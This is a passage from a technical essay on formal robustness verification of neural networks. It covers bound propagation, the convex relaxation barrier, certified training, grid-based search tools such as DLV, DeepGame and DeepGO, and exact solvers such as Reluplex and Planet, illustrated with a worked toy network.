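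### Larger regions and deeper networks

The safe twin shows how quickly a bound can deteriorate as the region grows. Keep the centre at 0.5 and increase the radius:

| Radius | True lowest margin | Interval bound | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.12 | −0.73 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | −5.16 | −3.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −9.20 | −6.40 |

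Up to a radius of 0.20, no ReLU is unstable and both bounds are exact. Beyond 0.25, the true minimum stays the same while the bounds keep falling. The triangle's upper limit is furthest from the real ReLU at u = 0, where the gap is −hl/(h − l). This gap doubles when h and −l both double.

Depth adds to the problem because each layer starts from the ranges that earlier layers produced. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds these together. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for both the sum and the difference, and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for their total. If each layer again outputs both a sum and a difference, ten such pairs of layers make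 the interval 1,024 times too wide.

The same paper measured the effect on digit classifiers from the 2022 verification competition, at a radius of 0.02. It replaced CROWN's ranges for some inner neurons with interval ranges so that two processors could share the work. The bounds barely changed with two layers of 256 neurons, but a lower bound dropped by as much as 5.64 with four layers and 792 with six.

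Linear bounds handle sums and differences exactly, but they lose precision at every unstable ReLU, which widens the calculated ranges of later neurons. If a neuron's input stays above 0.1 but its calculated range starts at −0.2, the verifier treats a stable ReLU as unstable and loses more precision.

### The convex relaxation barrier

α-CROWN can tighten a bound by choosing better lines, but Salman and colleagues showed that such improvements have a limit. Methods such as intervals, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN replace each activation function separately with convex limits. No method of this kind can give a tighter bound than solving the relaxed problem exactly with the tightest convex set around each activation function. For ReLUs, that set is the triangle.

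Some verifiers use the dual, a second optimisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLUs, sigmoids and most other common activation functions, the dual of the original network gives the same best bound as the dual of the relaxed one. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" tested how much the limits of convex relaxation matter in practice by computing the best bound the method allows on real networks. This meant solving linear programs for the lowest and highest input of every neuron, layer by layer, and then another for each wrong label. The experiments ran on 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 processor-years. The comparison included the PGD attack, a fast algorithm by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that works from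 the dual problem, and Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver with an hour for each picture.

The table shows results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The exact solver's column gives the share of test pictures that the network mislabels somewhere in the region. The share is given as a range where the solver ran out of time on some pictures.

| Training | Radius | Mislabelled, by exact solver | Not proven safe, best relaxation | Not proven safe, fast bound |
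|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD's pictures | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To improve the bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To improve the bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the network trained with pictures generated by PGD, even the best relaxation failed to prove safety for at least 27% of the test pictures that were safe throughout the region. In all seven such tests that Salman and colleagues ran on networks with ordinary or PGD training, the best relaxation removed less than half of the fast bound's excess over the true figure, wherever that figure lies within the exact solver's range.

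The barrier mattered much less for networks trained to have good bounds. For one such network, at a radius of 0.3, the best relaxation removed about 95% of the excess. But that network mislabelled 39% of unaltered digits, so it was not a useful classifier.

Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest safe radius around each of ten pictures. For networks trained on handwritten digits, either ordinarily or with PGD, PGD found misclassifications at 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could certify. Part of this gap may exist because PGD missed closer misclassifications.

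### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation function on its own, using just the range of its input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a method that still relaxes one neuron at a time but also uses the individual inputs to that neuron's weighted sum.

For example, the larger of two inputs x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle allows the ReLU to reach (x − y + 1)/2, so at x = y = 1 the calculated maximum is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. A relaxation that uses x and y separately can add the limits ReLU(x − y) ≤ x and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which both hold everywhere in the square. The second limit lowers the calculated maximum to exactly 1, because y + (1 − y) = 1. This refinement does not tighten the bounds for the example network, because every neuron in it has a single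 input.

The example network requires limits on several neurons together. We can form the smallest convex set containing every combination of x and the four ReLU outputs that the real network can produce. The margin is a linear function of these five numbers, so its lowest value on the convex set occurs at one of the real combinations. The bounds are then exactly −0.4 and 0.1. The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer, but it is seldom practical for a large one, because a single hidden layer can encode a hard logic problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in this way.

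With two hidden layers, even the tightest convex set around each layer's outputs can be too loose. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), and later layers compute the margin |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| − 0.25. For every x in this range, a or b is zero, so the margin is at least 0.25. But the convex set around the first layer's outputs contains a = b = 0.5, halfway between the outputs for x = 1 and x = −1. The margin there is −0.25, so the verifier can't prove the region safe.

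Other methods use semidefinite programming, which can relate the neurons of a layer to each other but requires more computation. Verifiers can also split the region or the states of its unstable ReLUs and bound each part separately. Most complete verifiers use the bounds this way.

### The same function as a different network

How loose a bound is depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. The safe twin's margin can also be written as

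0.8 + 0.4x − 20 ReLU(0.05 − ReLU(x − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − x))

The two inner ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 0.75. The output of the outer ReLU therefore peaks at 0.05 when x = 0.75 and is zero when x is below 0.70 or above 0.80. This network gives the same margin as the safe twin for every x.

Interval bounds now place the spike between 0 and 0.05, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 instead of −9.2. The triangle relaxation gives exactly 0.1, which proves the region safe. It does not certify the other network, even though an attacker who could only run the two networks could not tell them apart.

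One possible remedy is to choose networks whose bounds are tight. Earlier work had shown that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that interval analysis cannot verify every safe region, even in one dimension. They place equally spaced points on a line and alternate their labels. For any ReLU network that classifies three such points, there is a box that should receive a single label, but interval analysis cannot prove that it does.

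These results are compatible because the approximation theorem allows a small error, while Mirman and colleagues require proofs for boxes arbitrarily close to the border between two classes. Their other theorem leaves some space between the boxes. If the points are 2 apart and each needs a proof for a radius of α, intervals cannot verify any network with one hidden layer at all the points once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more, where ⌈2/α⌉ is 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, nine points are already too many. Networks with one hidden layer can classify all of these points robustly, so intervals fail to verify some networks that are safe.

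### Training networks for their bounds

Certified training adjusts the weights using bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each training picture. Instead of lowering the loss on the picture itself, as ordinary training does, it lowers the loss the network would have if it produced the worst outputs those bounds allow. The network learns both to classify the pictures correctly and to have bounds tight enough to prove that the classification holds throughout each region.

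Suppose training keeps the example network's original form and only scales the safe twin's weights of −20, 40 and −20 by a common factor. The interval bound reaches zero when the weights have shrunk to −1.6, 3.2 and −1.6, which reduces the dip from 1.0 to 0.08. The network would then no longer fit data that require a deep dip. If the spike is moved to a second layer, the interval bound allows a weight of up to 16 and a dip of 0.8. Training can therefore gain a lot by rearranging a network, but may sacrifice accuracy if it does not find such an arrangement.

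A loose bound can still be good for training. Salman and colleagues point to work by Sven Gowal and colleagues, who trained with interval bounds, which are usually among the loosest, and after careful tuning obtained the best verified accuracy of the time. Training changes the weights until even this simple calculation gives useful results, so the bound doesn't need to be tight on ordinary networks.

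Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves safe. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best result on CIFAR-10 at 60.5%, while ordinary networks labelled more than 95% of unaltered pictures correctly. The networks in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 report come from a later method, MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks during training:

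| Pictures and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Verifier timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, left so many images undecided for the wide network at 2/255 that the true share of safe images could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. For the standard network, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network's lower certified accuracy therefore does not show that it is less robust.

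### Where these methods stand in 2026

Bounding alone settles some questions, but far fewer than bounding combined with a search. SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the 2026 competition, runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if all three fail. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, proved 1,982. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because SuperSimple took part in 17 sets of questions and α,β-CROWN in 24. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. PyRAT, which came third, relies on zonotopes.

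Speed makes this combination possible, since a search may need bounds for thousands of smaller cases. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes Scepter, an implementation that computed DeepPoly's bounds for nine networks about 7 to 24 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built. Network size is also less of an obstacle than it was for Pulina and Tacchella. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* ran CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and more than a billion weights. This took 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or half that on each of two.

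Researchers are also designing more expressive shapes. A constrained zonotope adds linear conditions on the error terms, which tightens the bounds but requires a linear programming solver. A hybrid constrained zonotope also has terms that can take only two values, so it can represent sets that are not convex. Extracting a bound from such a shape normally takes exponential time, but *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) uses duality to avoid this. In September 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth in that year's competition, published CLAD, a constrained domain, and ZonoGPT, a step towards a domain for large GPT models.

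Language models like GPT are transformers, which multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input. These operations are harder to enclose than a ReLU. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) measured how loose CROWN is on parts of GPT-2 when one token (a word or piece of a word) varies within a small ball. CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of the largest errors that each operation could cause on its own, with a median of 1.63. The cause resembles the one in the example network, where the bound combines worst cases that no single input produces. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per calculation, while a method based on semidefinite programming took a median of 10 seconds on the easier of two versions of the task.

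The shape of the region also matters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a small language model. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different words. With an ordinary ball of radius 0.002 around the input, the bounds were so loose that both heads got the same result. With a shape fitted to sets of five paraphrases, the two heads got different results.

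Even without an exact solver for such models, one can measure how much a bound leaves undecided. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) first checked CROWN on a toy ReLU network, where it certified the same radius as a complete solver. For a transformer, the paper reports both the radius that CROWN can certify and the radius at which PGD finds a violation. The true limit lies between the two. If the radii are 0.02 and 0.05, for instance, a region of radius 0.03 could contain a misclassification that PGD missed.

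## Exhaustive search of a grid

Bounding methods cover every input in the region but seldom return a misclassified one. DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a 2016 tool by Huang and colleagues, instead tests a finite grid of points, so any misclassification it reports is real. Its "safe" verdict is wrong, however, if the network misclassifies an input between those points.

### Manipulations and ladders

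A manipulation is a small, fixed change to an input. In DLV, each manipulation adds a set amount to some of the input's values, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest unchanged. An input with two values has eight possible manipulations, one towards each neighbouring point on a square grid. An input with d values has 3ᵈ − 1.

The search starts at the original input, applies one manipulation, then another, and continues until the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call such a sequence a ladder, and they require two things of the set of ladders:

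- It must be complete. Wherever a ladder has reached, other ladders must continue from there with each of the other manipulations, so that together they form a tree.
- It must be covering. Each manipulation defines a box with the old input at one corner and the new input at the opposite corner, and these boxes must together contain the whole region.

If the label never changes along any ladder, the network is safe with respect to the manipulations, but this result covers only the grid points.

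### What the theorems guarantee

If the whole region is safe, so is the grid (Theorem 1 of the paper), because the grid points are part of the region. The converse, Theorem 2, holds only if every manipulation is minimal. A manipulation is minimal if every input in its box has the same label as at least one of its two ends. The two ends may have different labels, since the search would detect the difference.

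To prove this, suppose all the grid points have the correct label but another input in the region does not. The boxes cover the region, so this input lies in one of them, and its label differs from the labels at both ends. The manipulation between those ends is therefore not minimal.

DLV's exhaustive search is guaranteed to find a misclassification, if one exists, only when the ladders are complete and covering and no misclassified input lies between neighbouring grid points with correct labels. Huang and colleagues write that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical", and that for a large network even deciding whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable.

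The condition is also close to circular. If every grid point has the correct label, showing that the manipulations are minimal means showing that no input between the points is misclassified, which is what the search was meant to establish.

The example network shows how much depends on the step. Its misclassified inputs lie between 0.7365 and 0.7632, and the grid starts from x = 0.5:

| Step | Grid points closest to the dent | Margins there | Result |
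|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 1.08 and 1.12 | wrongly "safe" |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.40 | misclassification found |
| 0.045 | 0.725 and 0.77 | 0.34 and 0.21 | wrongly "safe" |

The step of 0.1 is not minimal, because the input 0.75 has a different label from both 0.70 and 0.80. The step of 0.05 is minimal, but only because a grid point happens to fall at the bottom of the dent. A slightly finer step of 0.045 misses the misclassified interval. Any step below 0.0267, the width of that interval, is certain to place a grid point inside it, but a user who knew the width would already know that a misclassification exists.

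On the safe twin, every step is minimal because the label never changes, so DLV's answer of "safe" is right there whatever the step.

### Refining the grid in the hidden layers

Huang and colleagues try to make the grid fine enough by repeating the search in deeper layers, where it changes the outputs of hidden neurons instead of pixel values. Each layer's grid must refine the previous layer's, meaning that every step in the previous layer must be reproducible as a sequence of steps in the new one. By Theorem 3, if the new grid is safe, the previous one is too.

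On the example network, a step from x = 0.70 to 0.80 changes the outputs of the four ReLUs from (0.70, 0, 0, 0) to (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0). The third output changes by only 0.05, so if the search uses the same step for every neuron, as DLV does for simplicity, that step can be at most 0.05. The hidden grid then includes the point (0.75, 0.05, 0, 0), where the margin is −0.4. The input x = 0.75 produces these outputs, so searching the hidden layer finds the misclassification that the input grid missed.

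The hidden grid also includes points that no input produces. For example, the margin is −0.42 at (0.70, 0.05, 0, 0), but the first output requires x = 0.70 and the second requires x = 0.75. DLV therefore has to map a hidden point back to the input. For piecewise linear layers, it does this with the SMT solver Z3 and discards the point if Z3 finds no matching input. For sigmoid layers, it uses the inverse function. DLV also uses Z3 to choose the ranges and steps for each new layer and to check the grid for changes of label.

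In practice, exact refinement led to very small steps and far too much computation. DLV therefore uses a weaker condition: the new grid must reproduce each earlier step only to within a set precision. With a precision of 0.2 on the example network, a hidden step of 0.1 would meet this condition, and the grid would again miss the dent.

The paper tests this on a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, which labels points as lying above or below a curve. The region extends 1.0 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), and the step is also 1.0, so the input grid has nine points. All nine had the same label, so the search at the input layer found the network safe with respect to its manipulations, even though the region contains misclassified points. DLV then varied the outputs of two neurons in the first hidden layer. When it mapped the new grid back to the input, one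 point had a different label.

This experiment shows the weakness of a coarse grid and the benefit of refining it. It does not show that refinement is always enough, because a grid in a deeper layer can be finer than the previous one and still too coarse. It also does not compare using the hidden layer with simply using a smaller step at the input.

### What the image experiments left out

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on much larger networks than earlier verifiers could handle, including VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with more than 138 million parameters. To do so, they searched only a small part of each network's behaviour.

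For handwritten digits, DLV began its search in the first hidden layer and could change at most 150 of that layer's 21,632 outputs, or 0.7%. For ImageNet, it began in the second layer and could change 20,000 of 3,211,264, or 0.6%. DLV picked the outputs furthest from the layer's average, on the assumption that changing these was more likely to alter the label. It could not find a misclassification that required changing any of the other outputs.

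DLV also divided the chosen outputs into groups, called features, and assumed that the features were independent. In the digit experiments each feature had five outputs, so 150 outputs made 30 features. If each output can go up, go down or stay the same, one feature has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and searching the 30 features separately takes 7,290 tests. Searching them jointly would take 3¹⁵⁰ tests, or about 4 × 10⁷¹.

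Searching each feature separately greatly reduces the work, but the assumption behind it can be false. Suppose the margin is 0.5 − ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b belong to different features and each can rise from 0 to 1. Raising either one alone leaves the margin at 0.5. Raising both to 1 lowers it to −0.5, a misclassification that two separate searches would miss.

The image experiments used a precision of 1.0 for refinement, and most followed a single path through the features instead of trying every order. DLV found a misclassification for one street sign after changing 6,346 outputs, and the network labelled the altered picture as a bird house. It reported another sign safe for 20,000 outputs, but with these settings that result does not rule out a misclassified picture near the sign. For one CIFAR-10 picture, DLV reported no misclassification when it could change up to 125 outputs,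 but it found one at 145.

### The comparison with two attacks

The paper also compares DLV with the fast gradient sign method and with the saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues, which changes the most influential pixels. The test used 500 randomly chosen handwritten digits.

| Method | Setting | Pictures with a misclassification found | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 |
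| Gradient sign | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 |
| Gradient sign | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 |
| DLV | 75 hidden outputs | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| DLV | 150 hidden outputs | 79% | 0.22 |
| DLV | 450 hidden outputs | 98% | 0.27 |
| Saliency map | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 |
| Saliency map | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 |

(θ is the size of the change to each chosen pixel.)

The gradient sign method alters every pixel, the saliency map attack alters a few, and DLV alters a limited number of hidden outputs. Because each method searched a different set of pictures, the third column does not rank how reliably they find misclassifications that exist. When DLV failed with 75 outputs, its set may have contained no misclassification, or the search may have missed one. An exact solver could have shown which was true, but the comparison did not include one.

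DLV also ran in its single-path mode here, which does not try every combination. The experiment therefore tests DLV as an attack but does not test its guarantee. DLV did reasonably well, but the saliency map attack succeeded on more pictures and needed smaller changes. DLV took one to two minutes per picture. The saliency map attack took about ten minutes, although it tried all ten classes.

In a separate test on one picture of a 7, DLV searched many paths at the input layer, using the same change per pixel as the saliency map attack. DLV found a misclassified picture at a distance of 0.14, while the attack found one at 0.17. This supports the paper's claim that a fixed heuristic can overlook a closer misclassification, though one picture is little evidence of how often that happens.

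### Real images are discrete

The best defence of DLV's guarantee is that digital images form a grid. An image file usually stores only whole brightness levels, so a pixel cannot have a level between 100 and 101. If the region contains only images that a file can store, and the search moves one brightness level at a time, every manipulation is minimal. Huang and colleagues rely on this argument, and write that the benefits of handling continuous inputs directly, as the exact solver Reluplex does, "are not yet clear".

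I think the argument is sound for the region it describes. If the example network accepted only inputs in hundredths, testing all 101 of them would find the three it misclassifies (0.74, 0.75 and 0.76). If it accepted only tenths, testing all 11 would be enough to conclude correctly that the network is safe.

For images, however, the number of tests is hopeless. If each of a handwritten digit's 784 pixels can go one level up, go one level down or stay the same, there are

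3⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10³⁷⁴

pictures to test. At a million pictures per second, a search over 22 pixels would take almost nine hours. Every additional pixel triples the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that verification is exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images".

The argument also does not apply to the image experiments, which began in hidden layers and changed each selected output by 1. Pixel values are whole numbers, but the outputs of hidden neurons need not be, so many stored pictures can produce outputs that fall between the grid points. Some networks read joint angles or speeds instead of images. These inputs have no natural smallest step, except the one set by the precision of the sensors or the computer's arithmetic.

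### How surveys classify DLV

Surveys disagree about DLV, mainly because they treat this assumption differently. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) reviews methods that might help to certify aircraft software. It lists DLV as sound and complete, noting that DLV assumes images are discrete. It also describes DLV as scalable because it ran on a network with more than 100 million parameters. The number of parameters does not measure how much of the region DLV searched, and an aviation engineer who relied on the survey's table alone could easily overestimate what a "safe" result means.

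*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that discretisation risks missing a violation unless the grid is fine enough to capture the important points of the output.

Liu and colleagues call DLV complete in all cases but sound only when the search tree is minimal. This fits the definitions used here, because a finite search always ends with a verdict, so DLV never returns "unknown", but its "safe" can be wrong. Their own version of the algorithm returns "holds" only when a separately computed set of possible outputs satisfies the property, which makes it sound but no longer complete.

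Two of DLV's inventors, Xiaowei Huang and Min Wu, co-wrote Huang et al.'s 2018 survey, which repeats the claim that DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. However, the survey lists DLV under methods that compute converging bounds, not under methods with deterministic guarantees, where it puts Reluplex and the work of Pulina and Tacchella. It adds that later work ensures minimality by limiting how fast the network's output can change.

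### Searching the grid as a game

The first of these successors, *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), keeps the grid but changes the order of the search, which it treats as a two-player game. One player picks a visually prominent part of the picture, and the other chooses pixels in it to brighten or darken. In the cooperative version, both try to find a misclassified picture as close to the original as possible.

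The program plays this game using Monte Carlo tree search, which is also common in board game programs. It builds a tree of possible changes one branch at a time. From each new branch, it makes random changes until the network mislabels the picture or the picture leaves the region. It then explores branches that led to close misclassifications more often, but it also keeps returning to those it has explored less.

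For a given step size, the game is finite, so expanding the whole tree produces every image on the grid and finds the closest misclassified one. A search that stops earlier can miss it. Wicker and colleagues estimate the number of states at roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for small images such as handwritten digits, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for ImageNet images, which is too many for any computer to expand.

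They therefore offer a practical rule that stops the search when the best result has not improved for a chosen number of rounds. The experiments that illustrate convergence use settings that correspond to 10 or 20 rounds. The rule measures how long the search has gone without progress, which gives little information about the part of the tree the search has not visited.

The method can be a very effective attack. On a prize-winning traffic-light classifier, it changed the label by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values, in about 0.3 seconds per picture. On handwritten digits, with a one-minute limit, it altered an average of 14.1 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's attack altered 8.5, according to its own paper, so the one-minute searches probably did not find the closest misclassifications.

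### A limit on the slope

Even a fully expanded tree covers only the grid. To say anything about the inputs in between, one must know how quickly the margin can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. In one dimension, K is a limit on the steepness of the graph. The example network's steepest slope is 30.4, so K = 30.4. The safe twin's is 20.4.

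Wicker and colleagues used such a constant to decide how fine the grid must be. They require a step of at most 2ℓ/K, where ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs with different labels. But ℓ has no useful positive value when the network's output is continuous, because two inputs just on either side of the border between classes can have almost the same confidence. They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test pictures, but an estimate from a limited sample can easily be too large, which makes the grid too coarse.

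Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, replaced ℓ with the margin at each grid point, which the program can simply compute. In one dimension, with step τ, their condition becomes

m(x) ≥ Kτ/2 at every grid point x.

Every input is within half a step of a grid point, and the margin can fall by at most Kτ/2 over that distance. If the margin is at least Kτ/2 at that grid point, it cannot drop below zero at the input.

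This condition replaces minimality and, unlike minimality, can be checked. With K = 30.4 and a step of 0.1, the example network would need a margin of at least 1.52 at every grid point, but its highest margin in the region is 1.2. The method therefore returns "unknown", whereas DLV with the same grid would wrongly return "safe". With the step halved to 0.05, the method finds the misclassification at 0.75.

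With a step of 0.1, the safe twin needs a margin of at least 1.02. Its margin at x = 0 is only 0.8, so the search again returns "unknown" at first. The step must shrink until the margin of 0.1 at x = 0.75 is large enough. Halving the step four times, to 0.00625, lowers the required margin to 0.064, and the search then proves the twin safe with 161 points.

This is much harder for images, for two reasons. First, the centre of a grid cell in 784 dimensions is 14 steps from its corners in Euclidean distance, instead of half a step, so every margin must be at least 14Kτ. Second, nobody can read the steepest slope of a large network off a graph. A common way to get a valid upper limit on the slope is to combine the sizes of the weights in each layer, which ignores the fact that slopes can cancel. For the example network, adding up the output weights without their signs gives 0.4 + 30 + 60 + 30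 = 120.4, so a step of 0.1 would require margins of 6.02. The search would still never return a false "safe", but it would return "unknown" far more often.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tight constant is difficult to estimate. In their tool, DeepGame, they assume that some constant exists and let the user choose the step. Their theorem covers the region only if that step satisfies the condition, so a user who has not checked it does not know whether the grid is fine enough.

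DeepGame bounds the distance to the closest misclassified input, using Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound and A* for the lower bound. When the bounds meet on a grid that satisfies the condition, the true distance is at most half a cell's diagonal less than the result. Both bounds improve over time, so a user who stops early can still see how much uncertainty remains, which a stalled tree search alone does not show.

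### Choosing the points as the search goes on

A uniform grid wastes tests where the margin is high. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the slope limit to choose each point in turn. After testing a set of inputs, their tool, DeepGO, knows that for every x

m(x) ≥ the largest value of m(y) − K|x − y| over all tested inputs y.

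In one dimension, the graph of this lower limit is a sawtooth. DeepGO tests the input at the lowest point of the graph, which raises the limit there, and repeats. The lowest margin found so far is an upper limit on the minimum margin. The search ends when the two limits differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

On the example network, with K = 30.4, the search starts at 0 and 1. The sawtooth's lowest point is then −14.2, at x = 0.493, where the real margin is 1.0. Two points now tie for lowest, one on each side, and the one on the right is at x = 0.743. The margin there is −0.20, so the search finds the misclassification with its fifth test at the latest. (It is lucky that the dent lies about three quarters of the way along the region.)

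The safe twin takes 17 tests before the lower limit is above zero everywhere, compared with 161 for the uniform grid. Most of the region needs only widely spaced points because the margin there is close to 1.

The result depends on K. A valid K makes every lower limit valid, but a large K slows the search. Ruan and colleagues therefore describe a faster option, which estimates K by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points by a factor greater than 1. They argue that this does not affect convergence, because testing more points eventually finds the steepest slope.

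That may be true in the limit, but a real search stops after finitely many tests. Suppose it uses this estimate from the start on the example network, with a factor of 2. The slope between 0 and 1 is 0.4, so the estimate is K = 0.8. The next test is at 0.25, where the measured slope is again 0.4. The lower limit is now 0.75 and the lowest margin seen is 0.8. The difference of 0.05 equals the tolerance in the paper's digit experiments, so the search ends and reports that the margin never falls below 0.75, although its true minimum is −0.4. An estimated slope can therefore produce a false "safe" result, which a proven slope rules out.

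To search over several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. To evaluate one value of the first input, it searches over the second, and for each value of the second it searches over the third. If every search took 17 tests, eight inputs would take 17⁸ tests, or about 7 billion. Ruan and colleagues reduce the work by comparing the unfinished searches and continuing the most promising one, but they prove the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs.

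The number of neurons matters much less, since DeepGO only runs the network and never writes out its neurons as constraints. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, DeepGO found the output range in 1.8 seconds. Sherlock, a solver-based tool, took almost eight minutes and Reluplex timed out, although the Sherlock and Reluplex results came from another paper and a different computer.

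In the digit experiments, Ruan and colleagues tested networks with up to 19 layers, far deeper than the exact solvers of the time could manage, but they shrank the pictures to 14 × 14 pixels and varied only eight pixels at a time. For one picture of a zero, they used DeepGO to show that the network's confidence in the right label stays above about 74% whatever values those eight pixels take. This bound applies only when the other 188 pixels keep their original values.

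## Exact search by splitting cases

DLV and its successors test individual points, so they need some assurance about the inputs in between. Exact verifiers instead divide the whole region into cases. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network has finitely many combinations of ReLU states, and every input in the region belongs to one of them. A verifier that fully checks every combination is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, provided it has enough time and makes no rounding errors.

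### Why finitely many cases are enough

A verifier first bounds each ReLU's input over the region, which often shows that the ReLU is always on or always off. In the example network, this settles the ReLU that switches at 0. The other three are undecided, which leaves 2³ = 8 on-off patterns, but only four of these are possible. For instance, the ReLU that switches at 0.75 cannot be on while the one that switches at 0.70 is off.

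| ReLU at 0.70 | ReLU at 0.75 | ReLU at 0.80 | Inputs | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 to 0.70 | 0.8 |
| on | off | off | 0.70 to 0.75 | −0.4 |
| on | on | off | 0.75 to 0.80 | −0.4 |
| on | on | on | 0.80 to 1 | 1.12 |
| any other pattern | | | none | |

Within each case the margin is linear, so a linear programming solver can find its smallest value and the input where it occurs. Here the solver returns x = 0.75, which the network misclassifies. For the safe twin, the smallest margins in the same four cases are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.12, all positive, which proves the region safe.

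*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that this procedure works for any ReLU network and any region with flat sides.

A verifier may discard a case, or a whole group of cases, only after proving that no input fits it or that no margin in it is negative. Any counterexample in the region has some on-off pattern, so it belongs to one of the cases, and the verifier can prove neither claim about a group that contains it. The verifier must therefore keep dividing that group until it finds a misclassified input. Discarding groups this way lets exact solvers skip most of the linear pieces that a piece-by-piece search would visit, without missing a counterexample.

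### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first ignores the rule that links them. If this looser problem has no solution, the region is safe. Otherwise, Reluplex repairs the ReLUs whose values break this rule, one at a time.

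Suppose it is looking for a negative margin in the example network. It could start with x = 0.5 and set the output of the ReLU at 0.70 to 0.1 and the outputs of the next two to 0. The margin is then 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, but the ReLU at 0.70 has an input of −0.2, so its output should be 0. Correcting the output raises the margin to 1.0. Correcting the input instead moves x to 0.80. The ReLU at 0.75 then has an input of 0.05 and an output of 0, and correcting that output raises the margin to 1.12.

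Repairs like these can repeat indefinitely, so when Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU a set number of times, it splits the problem into one case with the ReLU on and another with it off. In the worst case it splits on every ReLU, and each remaining problem is an ordinary linear program. In many problems, repairs and tighter bounds settle most ReLUs without a split.

General-purpose SMT solvers can also handle ReLU networks, but they have to go through very many combinations. Ehlers notes that Reluplex scaled orders of magnitude better than the solvers MathSAT and Yices.

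### Planet: learning from impossible combinations

Ehlers's solver, Planet, uses a SAT solver to choose states. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. Before each new choice, a linear programming solver checks whether any input fits the states chosen so far, using the triangle relaxation for the ReLUs that are still undecided. If the linear program has no solution, Planet discards every pattern that extends the current choices.

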